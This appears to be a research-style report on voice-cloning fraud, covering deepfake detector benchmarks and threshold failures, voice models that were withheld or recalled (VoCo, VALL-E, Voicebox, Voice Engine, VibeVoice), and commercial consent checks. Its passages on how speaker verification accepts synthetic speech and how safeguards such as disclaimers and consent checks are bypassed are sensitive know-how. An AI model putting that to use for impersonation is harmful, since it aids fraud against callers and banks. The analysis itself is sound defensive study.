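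*AUDDT* (Zhu, Guimarães and colleagues, 2025) presents a toolkit that finds gaps in a detector's performance by running it on 31 datasets. The researchers tried it on a popular detector that combines wav2vec 2.0 with AASIST and was trained to recognise fakes using only the 2019 ASVspoof data. The detector's median accuracy was 83%. It exceeded 90% on the 2019 and 2021 ASVspoof tests, but fell to near chance on a collection of celebrities' speech and to 26% on a Japanese one. It also labelled 82% of genuine recordings as fake after speech-enhancement software had cleaned them. Video calls often use such software, so this weakness could affect many honest speakers.

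Some failures in the comparison depend on what counts as fake. The detector was right about only 2% of the recordings in the WaveFake dataset, which contains real sentences that a vocoder has taken apart and rebuilt. Zhu and colleagues label them genuine because the speaker did say those words. Lopez and colleagues trained their detector on recordings of the same kind, labeled as fake. Both choices are reasonable, but a company buying a detector needs to know which one its developers made.

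Another toolkit, Speech DF Arena, covers 14 datasets and has a public leaderboard. In November 2026, four commercial detectors on the leaderboard had EERs between 0.38% and 0.79% on ASVspoof 5 data, according to *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), a competitor's paper. The leaderboard doesn't document which part of the data it uses, so it is unclear how these results compare with the 2.59% from the challenge.

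### When the threshold is wrong

A detector can have an acceptable EER and still be useless. In *When EER Hides Deployment Failure*, Zhou and Wang (2026) tested the same type of detector as Zhu and colleagues had. Its EER was 0.21% on the 2019 data and 11.2% on In-the-Wild. But at the threshold that produced the 0.21% EER, it rejected 78.7% of the genuine In-the-Wild clips and accepted only 0.3% of the fakes.

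The EER did not reveal this failure because researchers calculate it with a new threshold for each test, which they can find only if they already know which clips are genuine. On In-the-Wild, the detector gave genuine speech much lower scores than it had given the clean 2019 recordings. It still ranked most genuine clips above most fakes, but most of the genuine clips now scored below the old threshold and were classified as fake.

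Zhou and Wang tried seven ways to correct the detector without labelled recordings. One treated the highest-scoring quarter of clips as genuine and the lowest-scoring quarter as fake, then rescaled the scores to match. On In-the-Wild, this cut the share of genuine speech the detector rejected to 47.3%. On a sample of the 2021 deepfake test, where 96% of recordings were fake, it made the detector accept everything. A bank would have the opposite problem, since nearly all its calls are genuine and the lowest-scoring quarter would be mostly honest customers. Zhou and Wang tested only one detector, and others may perform better. But none of the seven corrections helped on both sets of recordings, so a bank would probably need labelled calls of its own to set the threshold.

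### One cloned call in a thousand

Even with the right threshold, most alarms will be false if cloned calls are rare. In the earlier example, a bank receives 100,000 calls, 100 of them cloned. If its detector had an EER of 5% instead of 1%, it would catch 95 clones and flag 4,995 honest callers, so fewer than 2% of its alarms would be real. For half the alarms to be real, the detector would have to still catch 95 clones but flag only about one honest caller in 1,000.

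ASVspoof's test sets don't resemble this situation. About 80% of the recordings in the ASVspoof 5 detection test are fake, and the cost measure is calculated as if 5% were. If accepting a fake still costs ten times as much as stopping an honest customer, the bank in the example would lose 1,000 units without a detector and 5,045 with it.

The detector can be worth using if each fraud costs much more than each false alarm. It prevents 95 frauds but raises 4,995 false alarms, so it pays for itself once a fraud costs more than about 53 times as much as a false alarm. If a clerk responds to each alarm by calling the customer back on a known number, at a cost of $5, the detector breaks even when a fraud costs about $263. If an alarm locks the account and drives the customer away, the detector may never be worth using. Berisha and colleagues therefore recommend using detectors to choose which calls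 need a second check, not to decide alone who gets access.

### Has the challenge slowed fraud?

No bank or telephone company appears to have published how many cloned calls its detector caught, how many customers it wrongly stopped, or whether fraud then fell. Pindrop, which sells fraud protection to call centres, sponsored the 2024 ASVspoof workshop, and the detection company Reality Defender entered a system in the challenge. Their involvement suggests that ASVspoof research reaches commercial products, but it doesn't show how well those products work on real calls. Outside researchers can't easily test this, because privacy law and commercial secrecy prevent them from getting most recordings of bank calls.

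The challenge's telephone tests concern an impostor who has to fool a machine, but in the best-known frauds the impostors fooled people. In 2019 fraudsters deceived a person at the British energy company. In early 2024 others got an employee of the engineering firm Arup to authorise transfers of $25 million during a video call in which, as Beheshti and colleagues recount, every other participant was a deepfake. Even a good detector at the bank would not have been used on either conversation. If banks make their voice checks harder to pass, fraudsters can telephone a customer's relatives or an accounts department instead, and the bank's own figures would show a success.

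ASVspoof has clearly made detection easier to measure and has helped make detectors better. The Intel team and Beheshti and colleagues both trained on its 2019 data, and their detectors made far fewer errors on recordings from the internet than detectors from 2022 did. That is a more substantial achievement than better scores on the challenge's own tests. No one knows whether ASVspoof has prevented any fraud, and the researchers can't find out without records that only banks and telephone companies have.

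## Voice models that were announced but withheld

Detectors only help after someone has made a fake, but developers can act earlier by publicly describing a new voice model without releasing it. Adobe, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI did this between 2016 and 2024, and Google did the same with some of its image methods. Of the four voice developers, all but OpenAI published their methods, so the time they gained depended on how fast others could rebuild the models.

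### Adobe VoCo

Adobe showed VoCo at its MAX conference in early November 2016. A user typed a new word into a recording's transcript, and VoCo added the word to the recording in the speaker's voice. The Register's *What's that, Adobe?* (2016) reported that the program could make a speaker say anything, given about 20 minutes of their speech.

*VoCo*, the SIGGRAPH paper by Jin, Mysore and colleagues (2017), reports that the program could synthesise only a word or a short phrase, because the rhythm of longer passages sounded unnatural. It used a recording of 20 to 40 minutes of the person's speech. An ordinary speech synthesiser first pronounced the new word in a generic voice. VoCo then searched the recording for fragments that matched this pronunciation and joined smoothly. To turn "sixteen" into "seventeen", it used parts of "else", "seventy", "want" and "seen". Zeyu Jin, then a doctoral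 student at Princeton, told fxguide in *What sorcery is this?* that the system shown at MAX used no deep learning.

Listeners who knew that one word might have been changed took VoCo's automatic edits for original recordings 57% of the time with female voices and 68% with male ones. After someone had adjusted the difficult edits by hand, the figures rose to 71% and 76%. Jin and colleagues also asked two audio experts to build four words with ordinary editing software. The experts needed 15 to 36 minutes for each word, and listeners rated their results below VoCo's. VoCo took less than a second for each word, after a minute of processing the recording.

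A skilled forger could already change one word in a politician's speech in half an hour. VoCo would have mattered more to people without that skill, or to anyone who wanted to forge recordings in bulk. Adam Finkelstein, Jin's adviser, expected it to raise the same questions about audio that Photoshop had raised about pictures, according to Princeton University's *Technology edits voices like text*.

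### Why VoCo never came out

PetaPixel's *OpenAI Has Us Asking* (2024) gives the usual explanation for why Adobe never released VoCo. Its writer, who had watched the demonstration, thought the program was too dangerous to release, and says "Adobe agreed and VoCo never saw the light of day". B&T's *Adobe Sneak Previews New Deep Fake Capability Prototype* (2024) also says Adobe buried a voice program after a backlash, but it dates the demonstration to 2019 and says the program worked from 30 seconds of audio, which doesn't match VoCo.

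Posts by Adobe staff at the time don't confirm the story. In *Beta Testing #VoCo*, a post on Adobe's user forum, Herman (2016) asked to try the program. An Adobe employee replied the same day that it was "still a research prototype" and that Adobe had not yet planned a product release. In June 2017 the same employee wrote that it was too early even for a private test. He acknowledged the ethical concerns and thought any such technology should include research on watermarks, but pointed out that editors had been able to alter people's words by hand for decades. He said Adobe would let people know "if and when" it had something for them to test.

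This is weak evidence that Adobe gave up a finished product on moral grounds, and it doesn't quite show that Adobe never meant to release VoCo either. "Not yet planned" leaves a release possible, and fxguide noted that many earlier MAX previews had ended up in Adobe's products. Adobe and Princeton also applied for a patent on the method in October 2017 and received it in July 2019 (Jin, Mysore and colleagues, 2019, *Text-based insertion and replacement in audio narration*). Companies patent many things they never sell, but the application suggests that Adobe still saw some value in VoCo a year after the demonstration.

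Fear of misuse may be one reason Adobe never released VoCo. A volunteer on the forum argued for years that Adobe's lawyers would never allow a release, but he didn't work for Adobe, and his main evidence was that nobody there had corrected him. Another possible reason is that the method was quickly becoming outdated. Jin told fxguide that the future lay in neural networks. By February 2018 Baidu's researchers could copy a voice from less than a minute of audio, according to New Scientist's *Baidu can clone your voice after hearing just a minute of audio* (2018). *Zero-Shot Text-to-Speech for Text-Based Insertion in Audio Narration* (2021) then presented a method for VoCo's task, inserting new words, that didn't need a long recording of the speaker. The evidence shows only that VoCo was a prototype that never got a release date, perhaps partly because of the ethical concerns.

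### Adobe's later voice tools

Adobe eventually released voice cloning. Adobe Research's *The Story of Project Dub Dub Dub* (2025) describes a tool that translates the speech in a video while keeping the speaker's voice. Jin was one of the main contributors. Adobe previewed the tool at MAX in 2023 and later built it into Firefly, its generative AI service. Adobe Research refers to the tool's "voice cloning capabilities" and describes safeguards that make it easy to detect when someone has added a new voice or used a celebrity's face.

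Translation also limits what the cloned voice can say, since the words should follow what the speaker said. The team has mentioned possibly letting users rewrite the transcript first, which would weaken this limit.

Firefly's Generate Speech is a separate tool that reads typed text aloud. It entered public testing in late 2025 with a choice of more than 50 voices (Adobe Research, 2025). Adobe made it generally available in August 2026, with a model from the voice company ElevenLabs as an alternative to its own. Neither announcement mentions copying a voice from a recording, so Generate Speech does not appear to clone voices, although the translation tool does. VoCo produced new typed words in a particular person's voice, and Adobe does not advertise either tool for that purpose.

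### Adobe's turn to provenance records

Adobe has been much more active in recording where media come from. It started the Content Authenticity Initiative in 2019 with help from organisations such as the BBC, The New York Times, Twitter and Microsoft, as Fortune (2020) reported. The initiative promotes Content Credentials, information attached to a file about its origin and edits. Dana Rao, then Adobe's general counsel, feared that if fakes became common, people "will not believe the lies nor the truth".

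A panel described in the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Video Provenance and the Ethics of Deepfakes* argued that provenance records could do things a detector can't. Nearly every photograph online has been edited, so finding an alteration reveals little about whether a picture is misleading. Much deceptive footage is also genuine video with a false date or place attached, so it contains nothing synthetic for a detector to find.

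By January 2024 the Content Authenticity Initiative had more than 2,000 members, and Leica and Nikon had built its credentials into new cameras, according to Fortune (2024). The New York Times, the Associated Press and Reuters had also committed to the system, but the pictures on their websites didn't display the credentials because a picture had to come from a supported camera. In October 2024 Adobe announced a web application that lets creators sign their own work (Adobe, *5–Year anniversary of the Content Authenticity Initiative*, 2024).

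None of this does much about cloned voices. An ordinary telephone call carries no credentials, and an impostor who posts a recording online can leave them out. As long as most genuine recordings also lack credentials, their absence doesn't show that a recording is fake. The Register had raised the reverse problem in 2016, when Adobe first mentioned watermarking, that people might dismiss a genuine recording because it had no watermark.

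### Microsoft's VALL-E

Microsoft announced VALL-E in January 2023 but did not make it available for download. The model cloned voices from three seconds of speech, and listeners rated the clones' similarity to the real speakers at 4.38 out of 5. Real recordings of the same people scored 4.5. Wang and colleagues, who developed VALL-E, considered YourTTS the best earlier system. Anyone could download YourTTS, which scored 3.45.

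Microsoft withheld the trained model but disclosed nearly everything needed to make another. Wang and colleagues reported the size of both networks, the training settings and the hardware (16 graphics processors). They trained the model on a public collection of audiobooks and used Meta's codec, also public, to turn sound into codes. Other researchers could build a similar model if they had the programming time and computing power.

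Wang and colleagues acknowledge that people could use VALL-E to impersonate a speaker or fool voice identification. They suggest that a detector for its output is possible and promise to follow Microsoft's AI principles as they develop the model further. They don't explain why it stayed private.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) made a clearer statement about its successor. In *VALL-E 2*, they call the model "purely a research project" and write that Microsoft had no plans to put it in a product or widen public access. They also discuss the risk of impersonation, but don't quite give it as the reason for withholding the model. For real-world use, they recommend a procedure to ensure that speakers approve the use of their voices, and a detector for synthesized speech.

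On two standard collections of recordings, VALL-E 2's clones scored better than real speech for accuracy, naturalness and resemblance to the speaker. The clones probably scored higher on resemblance because the test compares both the clone and the real recording with a single sample. The clone imitates that sample's mood and sound quality, while the person may have sounded different on another occasion. Chen and colleagues published this method in detail too.

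Microsoft does not appear to have released either model by late 2026, although it did release, and then withdraw, a different one called VibeVoice.

### Meta's Voicebox

Meta announced Voicebox in June 2023. Le, Vyas and colleagues (2023) trained the model to fill in a missing stretch of speech, using the rest of the recording and the full transcript. To clone a voice, a user gives it a sample of the speaker and treats the new sentence as the missing stretch. Meta said a two-second sample was enough. The same training allowed Voicebox to replace a misspoken word, as VoCo had done, to remove background noise and to reproduce a speaker's voice in another of its six languages.

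The team trained the English version of Voicebox on 60,000 hours of audiobooks, the same amount as for VALL-E. A speech recognition program transcribed 1.9% of Voicebox's words incorrectly, against 5.9% of VALL-E's. Voicebox also scored higher for resemblance to the speaker, at 0.681 against 0.580 on a scale from −1 to 1. It was up to 20 times faster. The resemblance score comes from a speaker verification program, so it is a rough guide to how well a clone might fool a bank's voice check or a human listener.

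Of the three companies that published their methods, Meta gave the plainest reason for withholding its model, Voicebox. It announced that it would not release the model or the code because of the potential for misuse, and that it had built a classifier to distinguish Voicebox's speech from real recordings. The paper, however, contains the training task, the equations and the network design. Voicebox appears to have remained private through late 2026.

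### OpenAI's Voice Engine

OpenAI announced Voice Engine on March 29, 2024. It could imitate a speaker from a 15-second recording, including in languages the speaker had not used. OpenAI had developed it in late 2022 and already used it for the preset voices in its own products, but let only a small group of partners clone voices with it. The partners had to get the speaker's explicit consent and tell listeners that the voice was artificial, and OpenAI watermarked the output.

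OpenAI said it was being cautious because the model could be misused, particularly in an election year. It also recommended that banks phase out voice authentication for account access. The company published sound samples but no paper describing the method, so outsiders had little to work from in reproducing the model.

OpenAI has since offered custom voices to approved business customers, who must supply a recording of the speaker giving consent. It does not appear to have made voice cloning available to the public.

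### How long the delays lasted

The table shows the time from each announcement to the first comparable system that anyone could download. For VALL-E, a system counts as comparable if listeners in the same test rated its clones at least as close to the real speaker as VALL-E's. No such test exists for Voicebox, so the comparison uses the automatic scores that each team reported. For VoCo, the standard is whether listeners accepted the edited speech as natural.

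| System | Announced | First public reimplementation | First downloadable system of similar quality | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VoCo | November 2016 | None known | VoiceCraft, March 2024, at the latest | At most 88 |
| VALL-E | January 2023 | 2023 | VoiceCraft, March 2024 | About 14 |
| Voicebox | June 2023 | 2023, code only | F5-TTS, October 2024 | About 16 |
| Voice Engine | March 2024 | None; no published method | Unknown; VoiceCraft came out the same month | Unknown |

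The figure for VALL-E comes from the listening test by Peng and colleagues, in which VoiceCraft's clones scored 4.34 out of 5 for resemblance and VALL-E's scored 4.07. But Microsoft's model was unavailable, so Peng and colleagues trained their own copy, using code that another programmer had made public in 2023. They used 9,000 hours of speech, while Microsoft had used 60,000. The original might have beaten VoiceCraft, in which case the true delay was longer.

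The delay would be 12 months at most if measured by naturalness alone. XTTS v2, which was public by January 2024, sounded slightly more natural than the copy of VALL-E (3.96 against 3.86), but its clones sounded much less like the real speakers.

F5-TTS can fairly be compared with Voicebox because it also learned by filling gaps in speech. Its developers reported a resemblance score of 0.66 and an error rate of 2.4% on recordings from the audiobook collection the Voicebox team had used. Both results are slightly worse than Voicebox's, but the two teams chose different recordings, so the difference is weak evidence that Voicebox is better.

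The 88-month figure for VoCo is misleading, because open programs for editing speech existed before VoiceCraft, including FluentSpeech in 2023, and nobody had much reason to rebuild VoCo once other services offered more. In October 2017 a teacher wrote on Adobe's forum that he hoped Adobe would press ahead with VoCo so he wouldn't have to use Lyrebird, whose voice-copying service was already available. Someone who wanted to copy a voice and didn't care whose software they used therefore had to wait at most about a year.

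For Voice Engine, the delay could be close to zero. OpenAI published no scores, and nobody appears to have tested it against VoiceCraft.

### What the delays were worth

People who favour withholding hope that defenders will use the extra time. A delay of 14 to 16 months is long enough for defenders to collect fakes and train a detector, or for a bank to stop accepting voices as passwords. There is little sign that the time produced working detectors. The open-source audio detectors that Chandra's team tested on recordings from 2024 did little better than chance, even though VALL-E had been announced more than a year earlier.

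Criminals also had other tools while these models were withheld. Robocalls imitating Joe Biden's voice went out in January 2024, when VALL-E and Voicebox were private and VoiceCraft did not yet exist.

Withholding a model's weights does more to stop people who lack technical skill. Public code is of little use to them until someone has trained the model, and training the largest version of VoiceCraft took about two weeks on four graphics processors. A research group can manage that easily, but someone who wants to commit fraud probably won't try. Keeping the weights private therefore probably kept voice cloning of VALL-E's quality off ordinary people's computers for about a year.

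How much abuse this prevented depends on how many would-be abusers used another tool instead. Suppose that releasing VALL-E would have led to 100 frauds a month, but that 90 of them were committed anyway with a commercial cloning service. The 14-month delay would then have prevented 140 of the 1,400 frauds. It might still have helped with the other 1,260, because a company that runs a cloning service can keep records and close accounts.

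The table only partly supports the common objection that others can rebuild a withheld model from its paper. Other programmers had code for VALL-E within a year, but a downloadable system of similar quality took longer because the paper didn't include the trained model. Publishing did speed up the competition, however. Chen and colleagues name nine later systems among those that VALL-E inspired. The 14-month wait for a downloadable system was a gain over releasing the model on the first day, but it may well have been shorter than if Microsoft had published nothing. OpenAI avoided helping competitors in this way by keeping its method secret, but that meant outsiders could neither check its claims nor learn from its work.

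The objection that rivals will publish anyway has better support. Five months after Microsoft announced VALL-E, Meta described a stronger system, Voicebox, but declined to release it because of the danger of misuse. VoiceCraft, which matched the copy of VALL-E, came out nine months later with open weights. It was largely the work of a university group in Texas, but two of its five creators worked at Meta. A company is unlikely to stop others from publishing such models if it cannot keep its own researchers to one policy.

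Withholding a model also keeps it from defenders, which was the main reason the VoiceCraft team gave for openness. The team had to build a substitute for VALL-E because it was unavailable. Microsoft and Meta could have avoided most of this loss by sharing labelled clips, as NVIDIA did with images from StyleGAN3. Meta's classifier for Voicebox was useful mainly to Meta as long as outsiders had neither the model nor a large set of its recordings on which to test the classifier.

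No count of abuse shows that any of the four decisions slowed the abuse. Voice-related reports in the OECD's incident database began to rise sharply two months after Microsoft announced VALL-E and kept it private, though they might have risen faster if Microsoft had released it. To find out, researchers would need to know which program produced the voice in each case, and victims of fraudulent phone calls rarely have even a recording.

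## VibeVoice: a voice model released and then withdrawn

Microsoft kept VALL-E and VALL-E 2 private, but in August 2025 it released another voice-cloning model, VibeVoice, for anyone to download. Ten days later it deleted the code and the larger of the two versions, and then explained that people had misused the tool. Other people put copies online the same day.

### What the model does

VibeVoice turns a script into a conversation, such as a podcast, of up to 90 minutes with up to four speakers. *VibeVoice Technical Report* (Peng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that needs only the script and a recording of each voice. An encoder compresses each recording into 7.5 frames a second. A language model processes these frames with the script and predicts what should come next. A smaller network then refines random numbers into the next frame of speech in ten steps, and a decoder turns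 that frame into sound.

The low frame rate makes long recordings possible. A ninety-minute recording takes 40,500 frames, which fit into the 65,536 positions the model can handle at once. At VALL-E's 75 frames a second, the same recording would need 405,000.

Microsoft built two versions of VibeVoice, around language models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. Twenty-four listeners rated six systems on eight long conversations, and the larger version averaged 3.76 out of 5, against 3.66 for a Google system and 3.40 for one from ElevenLabs. The larger version was also much better at keeping a speaker's voice, scoring 0.692 for resemblance against the smaller version's 0.548. The smaller version did better, at 0.689, on short English sentences, which are probably closer to what a telephone fraudster needs.

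### The safeguards it shipped with

The technical report briefly warns about impersonation, fraud and disinformation and tells users not to mislead anyone, but it describes no technical safeguards. Microsoft described some on the model card, the information page that accompanies a downloadable model. On the larger model's original card, preserved in a re-upload titled *VibeVoice*, Microsoft wrote that it had added a spoken disclaimer and an inaudible watermark to every audio file. A later card for the smaller model, which survives in Jinstudio's *VibeVoice*, also mentions logging users' requests and publishing statistics on abuse every quarter. Microsoft can log requests to a demonstration it hosts, but not to a copy running on someone's own computer.

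Microsoft also listed forbidden uses in the model card, including cloning a real person's voice without "explicit, recorded consent" for satire, advertising, ransom or getting past a voice check. But nothing in the model checked for consent, and the MIT licence under which Microsoft released VibeVoice didn't require users to follow these restrictions. The licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute software as long as they keep the copyright notice.

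Neither the report nor the card includes a test of how well the disclaimer and watermark resist removal. AEmotion Studio's *VibeVoice*, a page offering copies of the models, describes both safeguards as built into the weights but gives no evidence. A spoken disclaimer is useful to honest podcasters and their listeners, but an impostor would want to remove it.

### Ten days in public

Microsoft released the model on August 25, 2025, according to its *VibeVoice* page (2025) on the code-sharing site GitHub. It released the weights of the larger version on August 26, and on August 28 it added a script for trying the smaller one on Google's Colab service.

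The fullest record of the withdrawal is PyPI's *VibeVoice* (2025), the page for a community copy in the main public library of Python software. Its maintainer wrote on September 4 that Microsoft had deleted the GitHub repository earlier that day, along with the larger model's page on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The maintainer put online a copy of the code saved about two days before the deletion, with a backup of the models. On September 5 Microsoft's repository reappeared with a statement about misuse and without the code. On September 6 the maintainer announced that unofficial software for training the model further was coming soon.

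AEmotion Studio dates the removal to September 5, one day after a user called aoi-ot uploaded a copy of the larger model. The maintainer's note is probably more reliable because it describes the deletion as happening on the day the note was written. Whichever date is right, the larger model remained available throughout.

lastdong started a discussion of *VibeVoice* on Hacker News, a forum for programmers. One commenter pointed out that MIT-licensed copies were already circulating and asked what damage Microsoft could still prevent by deleting its own.

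### Two versions of the notice

Microsoft said in its first notice that it had found people using the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent". It had therefore disabled the repository "until we are confident that out-of-scope use is no longer possible". This suggested that the code might return, but Microsoft could hardly ever meet that condition, because no developer can be confident that nobody will misuse a program that runs on other people's computers.

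In December, a copy of Microsoft's *VibeVoice* page (2025) still included the notice that the repository had been disabled, directly below the announcement of a new model in that repository. By May 2026, Microsoft had kept the notice's date of September 5, 2025 and its sentence about misuse, but had changed the ending to say only that it had "removed the VibeVoice-TTS code from this repository". The new wording is more accurate and no longer suggests that the code will come back.

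The two notices describe the misuse in the same way and give almost no detail. Microsoft's documentation, copied in *VibeVoice-TTS*, uses stronger wording, replacing the installation instructions with "Disabled due to widespread misuse." Microsoft has published no figures that would show whether the misuse was widespread or limited to a few instances.

Despite the withdrawal, the peer-reviewed version of *VibeVoice* (Peng, Yu and colleagues, 2026), for the machine learning conference ICLR, still directs readers to the repository for the code and the trained model. Its main text no longer includes the warning about deepfakes.

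### What remained available

Microsoft never withdrew the smaller model's weights. In August 2026, the files it had uploaded a year earlier were still on its *VibeVoice-1.5B* page on Hugging Face. Only the code for running them was gone, and that was easy to find elsewhere.

The main source was vibevoice-community (2025), a copy of the repository that volunteers set up on September 4 to keep the code available. It links to both models, and volunteers have since added software for adapting them to a new language or voice. Microsoft had planned to release such training code itself. *Embedded VibeVoice* explains that the developers of an add-on for ComfyUI, a popular program for running generative models, copied the deleted code into the add-on so that it would keep working whatever happened to the original.

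Copies of the larger model's weights also came from more than one source. One re-upload, again called *VibeVoice*, came from ModelScope, another model-hosting site, which listed the weights under Microsoft's name. The uploader argued that the MIT licence permits redistribution. Copies were still on Hugging Face in August 2026, so either Microsoft had not asked for their removal or the request had failed.

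By then the larger model was also becoming available in Transformers, Hugging Face's widely used library for running AI models. Microsoft's original to-do list had included adding VibeVoice to the library. In late August 2026, users could run a repackaged version of the larger model, VibeVoice-7B-hf, with the development version of Transformers, but not yet with an official release. The instructions for VibeVoice-7B-hf present voice cloning as an ordinary feature.

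Nobody has a full count of the copies. On August 24, 2026, Hugging Face listed 85 models that cited the *VibeVoice Technical Report*, but some are Microsoft's own and not all of them clone voices.

### A successor with fixed voices

On December 3, 2025, Microsoft released VibeVoice-Realtime, a smaller model that starts producing speech about 300 milliseconds after it receives text. It generates one speaker at a time and has no built-in way to copy a new voice. Microsoft supplies the voices as preprocessed files (25, by AEmotion Studio's count), and anyone who wants another voice has to ask the company.

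According to the *VibeVoice* model card, Microsoft removed the encoder from the published model so that users could not create voices of their own. The rest of the model can still clone voices. The card reports a resemblance score of 0.695 on a standard test of audiobook recordings, compared with 0.662 for Meta's Voicebox and 0.643 for Microsoft's VALL-E 2, both of which the companies had kept private.

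This restriction is a much better safeguard than a list of forbidden uses because it doesn't depend on the user's good intentions. It also suits this model, since fast speech is useful for live telephone calls and a version that could imitate anyone would have been more dangerous to the public than a podcast generator. Some evidence suggests the restriction held at first. The volunteers who had restored the deleted code within a day added support for the new model on December 4, but their instructions list voice cloning as unsupported "for now".

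Offering only fixed voices fails people with good reasons to copy a voice, such as patients who are losing their own. It also does nothing against frauds in which the caller only has to sound like a plausible stranger, such as a bank clerk.

Many people evidently have a use for a model with fixed voices, as the monthly downloads on Hugging Face suggest.

| Model | Downloads in a month | Date of count |
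|---|---|---|
| Realtime, Microsoft's page | 268,239 | March 4, 2026 |
| Realtime, Microsoft's page | 649,000 | July 28, 2026 |
| Smaller original model, Microsoft's page | 35,100 | July 28, 2026 |
| Larger original model, one re-upload | 3 | August 8, 2026 |

The July figures come from Microsoft's *VibeVoice* collection. They don't show that users preferred fixed voices, since the new model is also faster and runs on cheaper hardware, and one person or program can download a model many times. The figure of three is for a copy of aoi-ot's copy, so it is a poor measure of how many people have the larger model. But Microsoft was still distributing a voice-cloning model on a considerable scale almost eleven months after the withdrawal, with 35,100 downloads in one month. On the new model's card, Microsoft recommends the other VibeVoice models to anyone who needs several speakers.

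### Can a developer recall open weights?

Withdrawing VibeVoice did not delay public access to the model, because the same files were still available at another address. By comparison, withholding VALL-E had delayed public access to an equivalent tool by about 14 months.

Training explains much of the difference. According to the ICLR paper, training even the smaller version of VibeVoice took about 170 hours on 64 graphics processors, using Microsoft's own collection of podcasts. Once the weights were public, anyone with a copy could use the model without repeating that work, even after the original was deleted.

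The withdrawal probably made casual use harder. Microsoft disabled its link for trying the smaller model online, which mattered to people without a good graphics processor. One Hacker News commenter needed 832 seconds to generate 66 seconds of speech on an old computer. Others would have followed Microsoft's links, found no code, and given up or chosen another program. Commenters in the same discussion recommended F5-TTS, XTTS v2 and several other open models, so someone who only wanted to clone a voice could have done so even if every copy of VibeVoice had disappeared.

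It is unknown whether misuse fell. Microsoft has not disclosed how many cases it found, what people did, or which of the two models they used. Knowing which model they used would help explain why Microsoft deleted the larger one but kept distributing the smaller one. The smaller model could still clone voices, so the decision makes more sense if the misuse relied on something that only the larger model did well.

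Microsoft might have been able to use the watermark to find out whether withdrawing the model reduced misuse. It could have looked for the watermark in fake recordings that victims and websites reported, and compared the monthly numbers before and after September 2025 with the trend in fakes from other open models. The quarterly statistics on the model card could have included these figures, but Microsoft does not appear to have published any.

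VibeVoice is also only one case, and it was a difficult model to recall. It was a prominent model from a famous company, released under a permissive licence, and enthusiasts had ten days to download it. A developer who noticed a problem within an hour, or whose model had attracted little interest, might have more success with a recall. A stricter licence would give the developer grounds to ask websites to remove copies, but no way to remove those on people's own computers.

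Microsoft could have avoided the need for a recall by releasing the fast model first. That model, which had fixed voices, was already listed as "on the way" in August 2025. Microsoft could then have watched how people used it and released the encoder needed for cloning later if the results were reassuring, since it had no way to take the encoder back once it was public.

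## Commercial voice cloning: consent checks, watermarks and tracing

Microsoft lost control of VibeVoice once people had downloaded it, but a company that keeps its model on its own servers can ask whose voice a customer has uploaded, refuse to copy it, watermark the output, keep records and close accounts. These services also matter more than downloadable models for everyday abuse, because a customer needs only a browser and a recording.

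### From Lyrebird to Descript

In April 2017 Lyrebird, a start-up in Montreal, announced that it could copy a voice from one minute of audio. Its ethics page warned that the software could cast doubt on recordings used as evidence in court, as Scientific American reported, and that people could use it to commit fraud and mislead diplomats. Neowin's *Lyrebird is launching an API to copy anyone's voice* quotes the founders as hoping that releasing the software to the public would "ensure that there will be no such risks", because everyone would soon know that voices could be copied.

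This argument works best when the listener has time to think, as a judge does when asking where a recording came from. A mother who hears what sounds like her son begging for bail money may have only minutes to decide. Knowing that clones exist also doesn't enable people to recognise one, and a fraudster who makes enough calls can succeed even if only a few people forget the warning.

Lyrebird had originally argued that making the technology widely available would protect against its misuse. By January 2018 it said instead that it was introducing the technology gradually so that society could adapt, according to The Next Web (2018).

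Descript, which makes audio and video editing software, bought Lyrebird in 2019. Descript's users could type a missing word and hear it in their own voice, as Adobe had demonstrated with VoCo. But Descript required speakers to record a statement of consent before it would clone their voices.

### How a spoken consent check works

The details vary between services, but in a thorough check the user first reads a statement into a microphone, ideally one that includes some randomly chosen words. A speech recognition program then verifies that the words are right. An impostor who wants to clone Anna's voice may have an old interview with her, but she is unlikely to have said the random words in it.

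The service then has to establish that the person reading is the person in the sample. A speaker verification program turns the statement and the sample into two lists of numbers, a and b, and calculates how similar they are:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The result lies between −1 and 1. If it is above a threshold set by the service, the service treats the two voices as the same and makes the clone. It should also keep the statement in case Anna later complains.

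A pass is fairly good evidence that both recordings contain the same voice. The check therefore stops an impostor who has only a clip from social media and can't produce the statement in Anna's voice. A pass doesn't prove that the speaker's name is Anna, because the program compares two recordings and doesn't check an identity document. It also doesn't show that she understood what she was agreeing to. Someone could trick her into reading the statement, and a narrator who consents to an audiobook may not expect to hear her voice in an advertisement.

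The check can also accept synthetic speech as a live person's. The ASVspoof organisers found that speaker verification wrongly accepts synthetic speech far more often than other people's ordinary speech. A careful service therefore also needs a synthetic-speech detector, but detectors still make mistakes on real recordings. According to NBC News' *AI can steal your voice*, Descript's consent statement is hard to fake without a clone from another service.

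That weakness is less serious than it sounds, because an impostor with a clone good enough to pass Descript's check has little need for another one. The bigger problem is that impostors can instead use a service without a check, or an open model such as VibeVoice.

Consent checks also exclude some people with good reasons to clone a voice. A patient who can no longer speak may have hours of home videos that recorded their voice, but be unable to read a consent statement aloud. A service could let a relative or doctor vouch for such patients, but its staff would have to review each case.

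### ElevenLabs opens to the public

ElevenLabs opened a test version of its voice-cloning service in January 2023. Users could sign up quickly, upload a clean recording just over a minute long and type whatever they wanted the voice to say. On January 29, members of the forum 4chan posted clips that imitated celebrities. Vice found one of a voice like Emma Watson's reading from *Mein Kampf* and another of a voice like the commentator Ben Shapiro's making racist remarks. One post with many of the clips included a link to ElevenLabs, which suggests but doesn't prove that its software made them. Fortune's *Artificial intelligence makes voice cloning easy* (2023) reported that other fakes soon imitated Joe Biden, Hillary Clinton and Bill Gates.

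The next day ElevenLabs said it was seeing more and more misuse. It said it could trace any clip to the user who made it, and that it was considering further safeguards: asking for payment details, asking for full identification, and checking every cloning request by hand. By February 1 it had decided to stop free users from creating custom voices, ban accounts reported for harmful content, and launch a tool to detect synthetic speech, according to The Verge's *4chan users embrace AI voice clone tool to generate celebrity hatespeech* (2023).

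Of the three safeguards, ElevenLabs chose payment, which was the cheapest for it and the least troublesome for customers. Requiring payment did address a weakness in its tracing. PC Gamer's *AI company promises changes* reported that ElevenLabs blamed the abuse on "free anonymous accounts". Tracing a clip to an anonymous account may reveal only a disposable email address, while a payment card usually leads to a person, unless someone has stolen it. But payment doesn't show that the owner of the voice has agreed.

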